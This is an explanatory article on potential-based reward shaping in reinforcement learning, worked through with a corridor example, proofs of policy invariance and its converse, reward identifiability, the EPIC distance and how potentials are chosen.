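Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the task reward, R, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property called policy invariance. The theorem holds for any Markov decision process with a finite number of states and any potential Φ. An agent that finds an optimal policy under the shaped reward, R + F, has therefore solved the original problem too, and if that problem had several optimal policies, they all remain optimal.

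*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) also requires Φ to be bounded, which matters only if there are infinitely many states. Without discounting, Ng and colleagues also require the task to have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it receives no further reward, and they require every policy to eventually reach that state. The corridor with γ = 1 would break the second requirement, because an agent that always moves left never gets to cell 4. Returns can then be undefined. For example, if an agent repeatedly gains 1 by entering cell 1 and loses 1 by going back, its total alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles on a value.

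The theorem holds even if Φ is a poor guide and the designer does not know how the environment works. Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that no other kind of added reward leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* trace the basic result to a 1975 paper by Porteus, who called it the transformation method.

### The corridor with potentials

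In the corridor, let the potential of each cell from 0 to 3 be its cell number. The goal's potential must be 0 so that no potential is left over when the episode ends. With γ = 0.99, the moves now earn the following rewards.

| Move | Shaping reward | Task reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 1 = 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
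| 3 to 4 | 0.99 × 0 − 3 = −3 | 10 | 7 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 2 = −1.01 | 0 | −1.01 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.99 × 2 − 3 = −1.02 | 0 | −1.02 |

An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 7. Its return is

0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.99² × 0.97 + 0.99³ × 7 = 9.70

This is the same return as without shaping. The agent receives 7 at the goal instead of 10, but the three earlier rewards make up for it. Discounted to the start of the episode, they are together worth 2.91, and so are the 3 points the agent loses at the end. Shaping moves part of the goal reward earlier, so the agent gets some feedback on its first move.

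An agent that shuttles between cells 0 and 1 gains 0.99 and then loses 1. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.99, and the round trip earns 0. The next table compares this reward with the bonus of 1 for every move to the right, on the same four routes.

| Route | Task reward only | With 1 per move to the right | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to cell 4 | 9.70 | 13.64 | 9.70 |
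| One step back, then to cell 4 | 9.51 | 14.37 | 9.51 |
| Back and forth between cells 0 and 1 forever | 0 | 50.25 | 0 |
| To cell 3, then back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever | 0 | 51.24 | 0 |

The last column matches the first because the agent starts in cell 0, whose potential is 0. If the agent started in any other cell, the two columns would differ by that cell's potential, which is the same for every route.

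### The shaping rewards cancel along any route

When the agent enters a state, it receives γ times that state's potential. When it leaves on the next step, it loses the full potential, but that loss is discounted by an extra factor of γ. The two amounts cancel, so the agent gains no shaping reward overall from passing through the state.

We can see this by writing out the shaping rewards for a route through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with each reward discounted to the start:

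- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

total shaping reward = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode has ended, s_T is a terminal state with a potential of 0, so the total is −Φ(s₀). If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀). With γ = 0.99, γᵀ is about 0.37 after 100 steps and less than 0.00005 after 1,000.

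The shaped return of any complete route is therefore its original return minus Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. If the environment picks the starting state at random, the shift is the average potential of the starting states, which the agent cannot influence either.

The proof doesn't use transition probabilities. The cancellation happens along every route, so it also holds on average when an action's outcome is random. The designer therefore doesn't need to know how the environment works. If the wall next to cell 0 has a hidden door to cell 4, going through it still returns 10 and the long way still returns 9.70.

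The potentials can even point in the wrong direction. Suppose cells 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, −1, −2 and −3. The agent now loses nearly a point for each step to the right until it enters cell 4, which earns it 13, and the direct route still returns 9.70. Learning would probably be slower, because the early steps toward the goal are all penalized. Parr says that even terrible shaping functions do limited damage, because the optimal policy remains the same.

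The telescoping argument also covers agents that can't see the whole state, because the intermediate potentials cancel along every route, however the agent chose its actions. The 1999 theorem doesn't apply directly to these agents, since it concerns policies that choose actions from the full state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents that saw only a small area around them, while the potential depended on their position on the full map. The guarantee was only approximate in their experiments because they stopped each episode after 324 steps, when γᵀ is still about 0.04. An agent that ran out of time therefore kept up to about 4% of the largest potential.

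Discounting also complicates the comparison with height on a hill. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) develops a version of vector calculus in which potential-based shaping corresponds to a conservative force. With discounting, two finite routes between the same states are guaranteed to earn the same total shaping reward only if they take the same number of steps. For infinite routes, the total depends only on the starting state.

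### Loops that lose or gain a little

The loop between cells 0 and 1 earns exactly 0 when the agent starts in cell 0, but this is a special case. An agent that starts in cell 2, moves to cell 3 and comes back earns 0.97 − 0.99 × 1.02, or about −0.04. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the general formula (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s) for what a loop of L steps earns when it starts and ends in state s. Here, that is (0.9801 − 1) × 2 = −0.0398.

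This loss doesn't make going in circles worse than the alternatives, because they have the same discounted total. If the agent repeats the loop forever, its losses add up to −2, which is −Φ(2). If it goes straight to the goal, it gains 0.97 and then loses 3, for a total of 0.97 − 0.99 × 3 = −2. If it walks back to cell 0 and bumps into the wall forever, it gets −1.01 − 0.99 × 1 = −2.

Every policy that starts in cell 2 loses 2 points in total to shaping. An agent that heads for the goal loses them within two moves, while one that keeps looping loses them a little at a time, forever. The robot that gets 5 points for each mail round would therefore still do better making its rounds than standing still.

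With negative potentials, the agent gains a little from each loop instead. Designers often use minus the distance to the goal, which in the corridor gives cells 0 to 4 potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. Going from cell 0 to cell 1 now earns 1.03 and going back loses 0.96, so the agent gains about 0.08 on each lap after discounting. This is technically a reward cycle, but it is harmless because an agent that shuttles forever collects only 4 points of discounted shaping reward in total. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects the same 4 points in four moves, along with the task reward.

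Bahrpeyma also points out that a single lap of a cycle may generate some shaping reward, although the theorem is commonly described as ruling this out. The theorem shows only that an agent can't improve its total by looping.

A training log that sums rewards without discounting can make a worse policy look better. With these negative potentials, 1,000 steps of shuttling between cells 0 and 1 earn 35 points before discounting, while the direct route to the goal earns 14.06. After discounting, shuttling forever is worth 4 and the direct route is worth 13.70.

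Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether a penalty for moving away from the goal is needed. They used two simple grid worlds, one with a wall and the other with a line of lava, where the agent had to find the single gap in the barrier to reach the goal. Using the straight-line distance to the goal, they gave some agents the full potential-based reward and others a bonus for getting closer but no penalty for moving away, much like Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent.

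None of the 20 agents with the one-sided bonus learned either task, and nearly all of their final test episodes contained loops. Stepping back and forth between two neighboring cells took six actions, including turns, and repeating this forever was worth about 2 points. The researchers considered this comparable to the return for reaching the goal. Of the 20 agents with the full potential-based reward, 17 succeeded in at least a tenth of their final tests, compared with 19 of the 20 agents with no extra reward. The straight-line potential didn't help much here, but it didn't change the task.

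### The same result from the Bellman equation

The telescoping proof compares whole routes. Ng and colleagues' result also follows from a comparison of individual actions, which gives a formula for the new Q-function. It starts from the equation that defines the optimal Q-function in terms of itself, known as the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, it can go inside the sum, because the probabilities T add up to 1. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again, which changes nothing:

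Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′))]

The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward, F, so the brackets now contain the shaped reward plus γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)). Now define a new function, Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Its largest value in state s′ is V(s′) − Φ(s′), because it subtracts the same number from every action available there. The equation therefore becomes

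Q′(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q′(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ in the next state. This is the Bellman equation for the shaped problem. With discounting, a Bellman equation has only one solution, so Q′ must be the optimal Q-function of the shaped problem. In short:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

In each state, the agent chooses the action with the largest Q′. Stanford University's *CS234 ProblemSession2 Solutions* shows that subtracting Φ(s) does not change which action this is, because Φ(s) does not depend on the action. The values in the corridor, with the original potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3, are as follows.

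| Cell | Φ | Q of right | Q of left | Q′ of right | Q′ of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9.70 | 9.61 | 9.70 | 9.61 |
| 1 | 1 | 9.80 | 9.61 | 8.80 | 8.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 9.90 | 9.70 | 7.90 | 7.70 |
| 3 | 3 | 10.00 | 9.80 | 7.00 | 6.80 |

We can check the entry for moving right from cell 2. The move earns a shaped reward of 0.97 and leads to cell 3, where the best action is worth 7, so the entry should be 0.97 + 0.99 × 7 = 7.90.

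The values for moving right used to rise towards the goal, and now they fall. This doesn't change the best policy, because the agent only chooses between moving left and moving right in its current cell, and the gap between those two values is the same as before. An action's advantage is the difference between its value and the value of the best action, and *Reward Shaping* points out that shaping leaves it unchanged.

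### Policies that are only nearly optimal

Agents rarely find a perfectly optimal policy, so a guarantee about optimal policies alone is of limited use. Suppose the designer in the corridor goes back to rewarding every move to the right, but with a bonus of only 0.2. The optimal policy is still to go to the goal, because the bonus is just below the limit of about 0.205. From cell 3, entering the goal is worth 10.20, while turning back and looping forever is worth 9.95. An agent might therefore come within 0.25 points, or less than 3%, of the best possible return on the shaped reward and never finish the task.

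Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of all policies and the differences between their returns. Ng and colleagues note that the identity Q′ = Q − Φ holds for the Q-function of any policy, not just the best one. If a policy falls 0.25 points short of the best return under the shaped reward, it also falls exactly 0.25 points short under the task reward.

*Reward Shaping* proves this by working backwards from the end of a task with a fixed number of steps. The proof first subtracts the final state's potential from the reward for ending there, so the identity holds at the end. One step earlier, the value of an action is the sum of its task reward, its shaping reward and the shaped value of the next state. The next state's potential is added in the shaping reward and subtracted in that state's shaped value, so it cancels and only the current state's potential remains. The same argument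 applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

Shaping changes the percentage differences between actions, because subtracting a constant changes ratios. In cell 3, moving left is 2% worse than moving right under the task reward and nearly 3% worse under the shaped reward, although the difference is 0.20 in both cases. With large enough potentials, the best shaped return can be zero or negative. The task return is therefore a better measure of how well an agent is doing, and adding Φ(s₀) to the shaped return recovers it.

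### Why the formula needs the discount factor

Parr remarks that in practice "sometimes the discount is skipped", which leaves a shaping reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This is simpler and seems almost the same when γ is 0.99. More recently, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) had language models write the reward functions. It did not require these rewards to include the discount correction, and it acknowledges that they carry no guarantee of policy invariance.

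We can find out what the omission does by comparing the two formulas:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in square brackets is the correct shaping reward, which adds the same constant, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy. The remaining term gives the agent an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step. With γ = 0.99, that is 1% of the potential of each state it enters. This repeats, on a smaller scale, the mistake of rewarding the agent for being in a good state.

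The previous section's figures for shuttling between cells 2 and 3 confirm this. Rewarding each arrival with the cell number gave a return of 250.25. One percent of that is 2.50, and subtracting Φ(2) = 2 leaves 0.50, which is the return when the reward is the plain change in cell number.

Potential-based shaping works like a loan. When the agent enters a state with a high potential, it receives an advance that it must repay on leaving. Later points are worth less, so if the loan were interest-free, the agent would gain more the longer it delayed repayment. The correct formula adds 1% interest per step, which exactly cancels the benefit of waiting.

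Leaving out γ does no harm in the original corridor, because the goal reward of 10 is much larger than anything the agent can gain by waiting. But suppose the designer cuts the goal reward to 2 and keeps the same potentials. Without γ, each move right earns 1, each move left loses 1, and entering the goal earns 2 − 3 = −1.

| Route | Task reward only | Shaping with γ | Shaping without γ |
|---|---|---|---|
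| Straight to cell 4 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| To cell 3, then back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever | 0 | 0 | 2.48 |

The agent now does better by staying next to the goal than by entering it. It gained 3 points from shaping on its way to cell 3, and entering the goal would take away all 3 and add a reward of only 2.

A discount factor closer to 1 would not solve the problem. With γ = 0.999 instead of 0.99, the extra reward per step is a tenth as large but keeps its value about ten times as long. Over an infinite run, the extra rewards add up to a weighted average of the potentials of the states that the agent enters. An agent that hovers between cells 2 and 3 therefore gets about 2.5 points for it, whether γ is 0.99 or 0.999. The extra reward disappears only at γ = 1, which is why the plain difference is correct for tasks without discounting.

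Leaving out γ also makes the size of the potentials matter. With potentials equal to the cell numbers, the agent prefers hovering if the goal is worth less than about 2.50. If the designer multiplies the potentials by five to guide the agent more strongly, this threshold rises to about 12.5, and the agent prefers hovering even with the original reward of 10. With γ in the formula, walking to the goal would still be the best policy even if the designer multiplied the potentials by a thousand. The γ in the shaping reward must also be the same one that the learning algorithm uses to discount rewards, since otherwise the potentials would not cancel from one step to the next.

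## Is the potential-based form the only safe one?

A bonus of 0.2 for every move to the right is not potential-based, yet in the corridor the best policy is still to go to the goal. So other kinds of extra reward can leave the best policy unchanged in a particular task. Potential-based shaping is the only kind that does so in every environment and for every task reward. Ng and colleagues proved this as the other half of their 1999 theorem, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* state roughly as follows:

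If F is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward R, no optimal policy under R + F is optimal under R.

In such a case, an agent that learns perfectly from the shaped reward will end up with a policy that is wrong for the task.

We can think of this as a game in which the designer chooses F, and an opponent who has seen F then chooses the environment and the task reward. The opponent wins if shaping spoils the task. To prove the theorem, we need to show that the opponent can win whenever F is not potential-based.

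### Two doors to the same room

Suppose F gives 1 more for moving right than for moving left, even when both moves lead from the same state to the same next state. The opponent builds a room with two doors that open into the same room. The task reward is 0.5 higher for the left door, perhaps because the right door is stiff and wears out the robot's motor.

| Door | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
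|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both doors lead to the same place, so the agent can earn the same reward afterwards whichever one it uses. The left door is better for the task, but an agent trained on the shaped reward uses the right one.

This argument is the formal case against rewarding actions. Making the bonus smaller does not help, because the opponent can also shrink the left door's advantage. A bonus of 0.001 for choosing the other door still outweighs an advantage of 0.0005. The harm shrinks with the bonus, though, since the agent loses only 0.0005 each time it picks the wrong door. To be safe in every case, F must give the same reward for any two actions that lead from one state to the same next state.

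### A detour that earns too much

Now suppose F depends only on the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. A bonus of 1 whenever the cell number rises satisfies this condition, but the opponent can still win.

The opponent picks a reference state, which we can call home, where the agent stays forever and receives no more shaping reward. For any two other states s₁ and s₂, the opponent compares going home directly from s₁ with going home through s₂:

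- direct: F(s₁, home)
- through s₂: F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, home)

Let Δ be the second amount minus the first. If Δ is zero for every pair of states, F is potential-based, with potential Φ(s) = −F(s, home). Setting the two amounts equal and rearranging gives F(s₁, s₂) = γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁).

If F is not potential-based, Δ is therefore nonzero for some pair. The opponent builds an environment where an agent in s₁ has only these two routes, and sets a task reward of Δ/2 for the direct one. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better for the task by Δ/2, but adding F makes the detour better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the task reward is a penalty, so the detour is better for the task, but adding F makes the direct route better.

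(If the agent also gets a shaping reward for staying home, the comparison has to include one such reward for the agent that arrives a step early. Steps that begin at home or lead nowhere need slightly different environments, but the idea is the same.)

With the bonus of 1 for a rise in cell number, suppose home is cell 4 and an agent in cell 2 can either jump straight there or go through cell 3. The detour earns two bonuses, worth 1 + 0.99 = 1.99 after discounting, while the jump earns one. The difference, Δ, is 0.99, so the opponent sets a task reward of half that, 0.495, for the jump.

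| Route from cell 2 | Task reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to cell 4 | 0.495 | 1 | 1.495 |
| Through cell 3 | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

The agent now goes through cell 3 only to collect another bonus. With the potentials from the previous section, both routes earn a shaping reward of −2, so the route with the higher task return remains better, however small the difference.

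Δ also shows how large a preference the shaping can reverse. If the designer uses those potentials but leaves out the discount factor, the jump earns −2 and the detour earns 1 − 0.99 × 3 = −1.97. Δ is then only 0.03, so the mistake matters only if the two routes are almost equally good. An agent that can repeat a detour and gain reward each time may lose much more, as the agent hovering next to the goal did.

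### What if the designer knows some of the rules?

A designer could fairly object to the last example, because the agent in the corridor cannot jump from cell 2 to cell 4. According to Jenner and colleagues, the 1999 result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions. In practice, the designer may know that the environment is a grid and be unsure only about where the walls are.

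Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is often still the only safe form when the designer can rule out some transitions in advance. They assume that whenever the agent might move from a state to either of two others, its choice of action could determine which one it enters.

Their proof is short. A shaping reward that is safe for every task must be safe when the task reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, so every policy must remain optimal when F is the only reward. This is possible only if F gives the same discounted total on every endless route from a given state. Call this total −Φ(s). It equals the first shaping reward plus γ times the total from the next state:

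−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging gives the potential-based formula. In one respect this argument proves less than the detour does. Every policy is optimal when the task reward is zero, so the argument shows only that shaping makes some optimal policies stop being optimal. In the detour, the task reward of Δ/2 makes the shaped agent choose wrongly.

The corridor meets their condition even if the designer knows where every move leads, because left and right lead to different cells. If the task reward could be anything, the designer still has no safe alternative to potentials. The bonus of 0.2 is safe only because we know the goal is worth 10. If the goal were worth 5, the largest safe bonus would be about 0.10, and a bonus of 0.2 would make the agent loop forever.

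Jenner and colleagues show that any F that preserves the optimal policies for every task reward also preserves the ranking of all policies. Requiring only that the best policy stay the best therefore allows no additional choices of F.

The theorem covers only added rewards that depend on the state, action and next state. Multiplying the whole task reward by a positive number is also always safe, and so is using a potential that changes over time, provided the shaping reward is γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t).

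Adding the same constant to every reward is safe in a task that never ends, because it is equivalent to giving every state the same potential. It is not safe in the corridor, because the agent stops receiving the constant when it enters cell 4. With an extra 0.2 on every move, an agent that wandered forever would get a return of 20, while one that went straight to the goal would get only 10.49.

### More freedom in a known environment

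In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) held the environment fixed and worked out which changes to the reward would preserve the set of optimal policies, among other things.

They found that a new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as the old one exactly when there is a function Ψ such that, for every state and action,

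expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

and the two sides are equal only for actions that were optimal before. Ψ is the new value function. The designer can choose any Ψ, set the reward for each optimal action so that the two sides are equal, and give every other action less.

This allows some drastic changes. If Ψ is zero everywhere in the corridor, moving right must earn exactly 0 and moving left can earn any negative amount, such as −1. The reward for reaching the goal has disappeared, but the only optimal policy is still to move right in every cell. The bonus of 0.2 also meets the condition, but narrowly. In cell 3, entering the goal is worth 10.20 and stepping back is worth 10.195.

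The drawback is that the designer has to know which actions are optimal, which is what the agent is supposed to learn. A designer who knew them could program the agent directly. The new reward may also fail if the environment changes, as it would with the hidden door next to cell 0.

When transitions are random, the designer can also change the rewards for individual outcomes, as long as the expected reward for each action in each state stays the same. For example, if an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, the designer can add 100 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 100 from the reward for reaching the other. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution. It preserves the whole Q-function, and the designer needs to know only the transition probabilities. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value.

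Skalse and colleagues thought it might be prudent to preserve the ranking of policies, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best one, but they left a full account of what preserves it for future work. We already know that potential-based shaping preserves the ranking. Redistribution does too, because it changes none of the expected returns, and so does multiplying the reward by a positive number, which keeps the expected returns in the same order.

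The bonus of 0.2 does not preserve the ranking of policies. Under the task reward, an agent that chooses each move by coin toss has an expected return of 8.36, while one that loops forever between cells 2 and 3 gets 0. With the bonus, the random agent gets 10.08 and the looping agent gets 10.25, so an algorithm that compared only these two policies would prefer the looping one.

The table gives some of the other results of Skalse and colleagues, leaving aside rewards for transitions that never happen.

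| What must stay the same | Changes to the reward that preserve it |
|---|---|
| The Q-function | Redistribution |
| The choices of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Redistribution and potential-based shaping |
| The return of every complete episode | Potential-based shaping with a potential of 0 in every starting state |
| Preferences between gambles over complete episodes | Potential-based shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and multiplication by a positive number |
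| Noisy comparisons between short stretches of behavior | None |

### Working backwards from behavior to reward

These results also matter for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from what people do. If two reward functions lead to the same behavior, no amount of watching that behavior will tell them apart.

Suppose we watch an expert in the corridor who always moves right. The expert may be getting 10 for reaching the goal, or 1,000. The rewards may be the potential-shaped ones from the previous section. The expert may even be getting nothing for the goal and losing a point for each move to the left.

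We can learn more about the reward from an expert who makes mistakes. Skalse and colleagues consider a standard model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, who chooses an action less often the lower its expected return. The frequency of each mistake shows how much return it loses, so we could rule out the reward that only penalizes moves to the left. We still could not detect a potential, because potential-based shaping doesn't change the differences in expected return between actions in the same state.

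Mistakes are useful in comparisons too. Suppose a person repeatedly compares short stretches of behavior and gets close calls wrong more often than easy ones. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, these answers determine the reward of every possible transition. If the person never made a mistake, the answers would show only how they rank the stretches. We might learn that they prefer A to B and B to C, but not whether they would choose B over a coin toss between A and C, and the best policy in an environment with chance may depend on this. However, the result relies heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes, which real people are unlikely to follow perfectly.

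Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the environment where the expert was observed, because the remaining candidates often have the same optimal policies. If the agent moves to a different environment, potential-based differences remain harmless, but other differences may cause problems.

For example, suppose a robot's grip succeeds half the time in a simulator and 60% of the time in reality. A learned reward might wrongly include an extra 100 for success and −100 for failure. In the simulator these cancel on average, so nobody would notice the error. In reality they add 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 to the expected reward for gripping. With a larger error, the robot might keep gripping things just to collect the extra reward.

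Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If redistribution leaves the data unchanged, the learned reward may give any expected value to each state and action whose transition probabilities have changed, even slightly. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state, because redistribution is impossible if they depend only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues also suggest collecting data from several environments to narrow down the candidate rewards.

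### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers who have learned a reward function often want to know how close it is to the true one. Comparing reward values directly can be misleading. In the corridor, the task reward and its potential-shaped version differ on every move, but they rank all policies in the same order.

In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), Gleave and colleagues introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, which ignores such differences. It first converts each reward function to a standard form. *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024), which uses EPIC in training, gives the formula. If m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s with a random action to a random next state, and M is the average of m over all states, the standard form is

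C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM

Apart from the constant γM, this is potential-based shaping with m as the potential. If someone has already added a potential Φ to the reward, m(s) contains −Φ(s) plus a constant, so the conversion removes Φ.

EPIC then draws random states and actions and calculates the correlation, ρ, between the two converted rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for a perfect positive correlation and 1 for a perfect negative one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. As *STARC* (2023) explains, two rewards that differ only by a positive factor and potential-based shaping therefore have a distance of 0.

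The calculation is simpler when rewards depend only on the next state, because the conversion then just subtracts a constant. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses this shortcut to compare the true reward with one from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance puts an upper bound on how much an agent can lose by optimizing the wrong reward. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well agents trained on the learned reward would do, even in unseen environments. Two other measures they tested wrongly treated equivalent rewards as different.

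However, a small distance does not guarantee good behavior in a particular environment. Suppose the random draws pick all states and actions in the corridor with equal probability, and leaving cell 4 earns no reward. Adding 1 for every move to the right gives a reward only 0.08 away from the task reward, but an agent trained on it never reaches the goal. The reward that only penalizes moves to the left is 0.58 away, yet an agent trained on it behaves perfectly.

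This happens because EPIC does not use the corridor's layout. Most of its random transitions are jumps the agent cannot make, and a fifth of them end in cell 4, so the goal reward dominates the correlation. A real agent can enter cell 4 only once but can collect the bonus forever. The penalty works only because the goal is on the right.

Jenner and colleagues also criticize EPIC for using impossible transitions, which they say can make distances unreasonably large. A later measure by Wulfe and colleagues, DARD, is meant to account for the environment's dynamics, but according to Jenner and colleagues it still uses some transitions outside the data, and its conversion to a standard form can change more than the potential. Jenner and colleagues propose a different standard form, which is the reward with the smallest weighted sum of squares over the possible transitions, chosen from all the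 rewards that differ only by a potential. The researcher still has to decide how much weight each transition gets.

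## How is a potential chosen?

Every potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but the choice of potential affects how long the agent takes to find that policy. Ng and colleagues suggested using an approximation of the optimal value function, V, which would itself be the best potential.

### The ideal potential

If Φ equals V, the shaped Q-function is Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V(s) is the largest Q-value in state s, the best action in every state now has value 0, so the optimal value of the shaped task is 0 everywhere. Any worse action has a negative value. In the corridor, the moves have the following rewards.

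| Cell | Potential | Shaped reward for moving right | Shaped reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 9.80 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 9.90 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 0 | −0.20 |

Even the reward of 10 for reaching the goal is cancelled, because the agent loses a potential of 10 when it leaves cell 3. Every next state is worth 0, so the agent can behave perfectly by choosing the move with the larger immediate reward. Where chance affects the outcome, it has to compare average immediate rewards, since a good action can still have an unlucky result.

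If the potential is the optimal value function, an agent whose estimates all start at zero already has the right value for the best action in each state. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agent then only has to learn the values of the other actions.

An approximation of V can help too. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) shows this for value iteration, which uses the known rules of the environment to repeatedly recalculate the value of every state from the Bellman equation. Each round multiplies the largest possible error by γ. Shaping changes the starting error from the largest gap between V and the initial estimates to the largest gap between V − Φ and those estimates.

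Suppose the estimates start at zero, the largest value is 10 and γ is 0.99. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 takes 459 rounds without shaping, but 230 if the potential is never off by more than 1. These are worst-case figures (the corridor needs four rounds). Canonaco and colleagues note that they concern computation. They do not measure how much less experience a learning agent would need.

The ideal potential is hard to use because finding V is most of the work of solving the task, which Adamczyk and colleagues call a circular problem. In practice, designers look for a rough approximation of V that is much easier to obtain.

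### The 1999 experiments

Ng and colleagues tested distance-based potentials in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could try to move north, south, east or west. Each attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise moved the agent in a random direction. Each step gave a reward of -1, and there was no discounting, so the value of a cell was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

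They estimated this value without solving the task. Away from the edges of the grid, a random move is as likely to bring the agent closer to the goal as to take it farther away, so an attempt to approach the goal makes 0.8 cells of progress on average. The potential was therefore

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal) / 0.8

Manhattan distance is the number of rows plus the number of columns between two cells. A cell at a distance of 8 from the goal has a potential of −10, because the agent should need about 10 steps to get there. Ng and colleagues also tried half of this potential, which underestimates the number of steps but ranks the cells in the same order.

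| Potential | Trying to move toward the goal | Trying to move away from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half of Φ₀ | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Φ₀ | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the immediate rewards don't indicate which way to move. With Φ₀, a move toward the goal earns 0 on average, as it would with the ideal potential. Half of Φ₀ still favors the right moves, but by a smaller margin. According to Adamczyk and colleagues, suitable potentials such as the Manhattan distance made training in grid worlds much more efficient.

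The second task was a grid with four numbered flags, which the agent had to pick up in order before going to the goal. The same cell could now be a good or a bad place to be, depending on which flags the agent already had, so Ng and colleagues included the collected flags in the state. They counted the goal as a fifth subgoal and used the potential

Φ₀(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the task as five equal stages and puts the agent halfway through the current one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45 and rises by 10 with each flag. Ng and colleagues compared this with no shaping and with a more finely tuned estimate.

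To use the flag potential, the designer needs to know only the order of the subgoals and roughly how long the whole task is, not the route between any two flags. However, the potential gives the agent no guidance between one flag and the next.

### When distance points the wrong way

Manhattan distance works well in an open grid, where the agent can always approach the goal, but it is less useful in a maze. Suppose the goal is four cells east of the agent. A passage leads straight toward it but ends at a wall after three cells, and the only route to the goal goes three cells north, four east and three south. The designer doesn't know about the wall and uses minus the straight-line distance as the potential.

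| Place | Straight-line distance to the goal | Moves actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 10 |
| End of the blocked passage | 1 | 13 |
| First corner of the open route | 5 | 7 |
| Second corner of the open route | 3 | 3 |

The potential is highest at the end of the blocked passage, which is the worst place in the table. With γ = 0.99, the three moves into the passage earn 1.03, 1.02 and 1.01, while the first three moves along the open route earn −0.08, −0.30 and −0.48. An agent that prefers whatever has earned the most so far will walk to the wall. It gains another 0.01 each time it bumps into the wall and loses 0.98 if it turns back. To reach the first corner from there, it must make six penalized moves in a row.

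The optimal policy is still to leave. If the goal gives a reward of 10, leaving is worth 9.86 from the end of the passage and staying there forever is worth 1. But the agent can't discover this until it has reached the goal, and the potential discourages it from going there. Without shaping, the agent would have had no reason to prefer the blocked passage. This may be why the straight-line potential helped so little in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, which also had barriers with a single gap.

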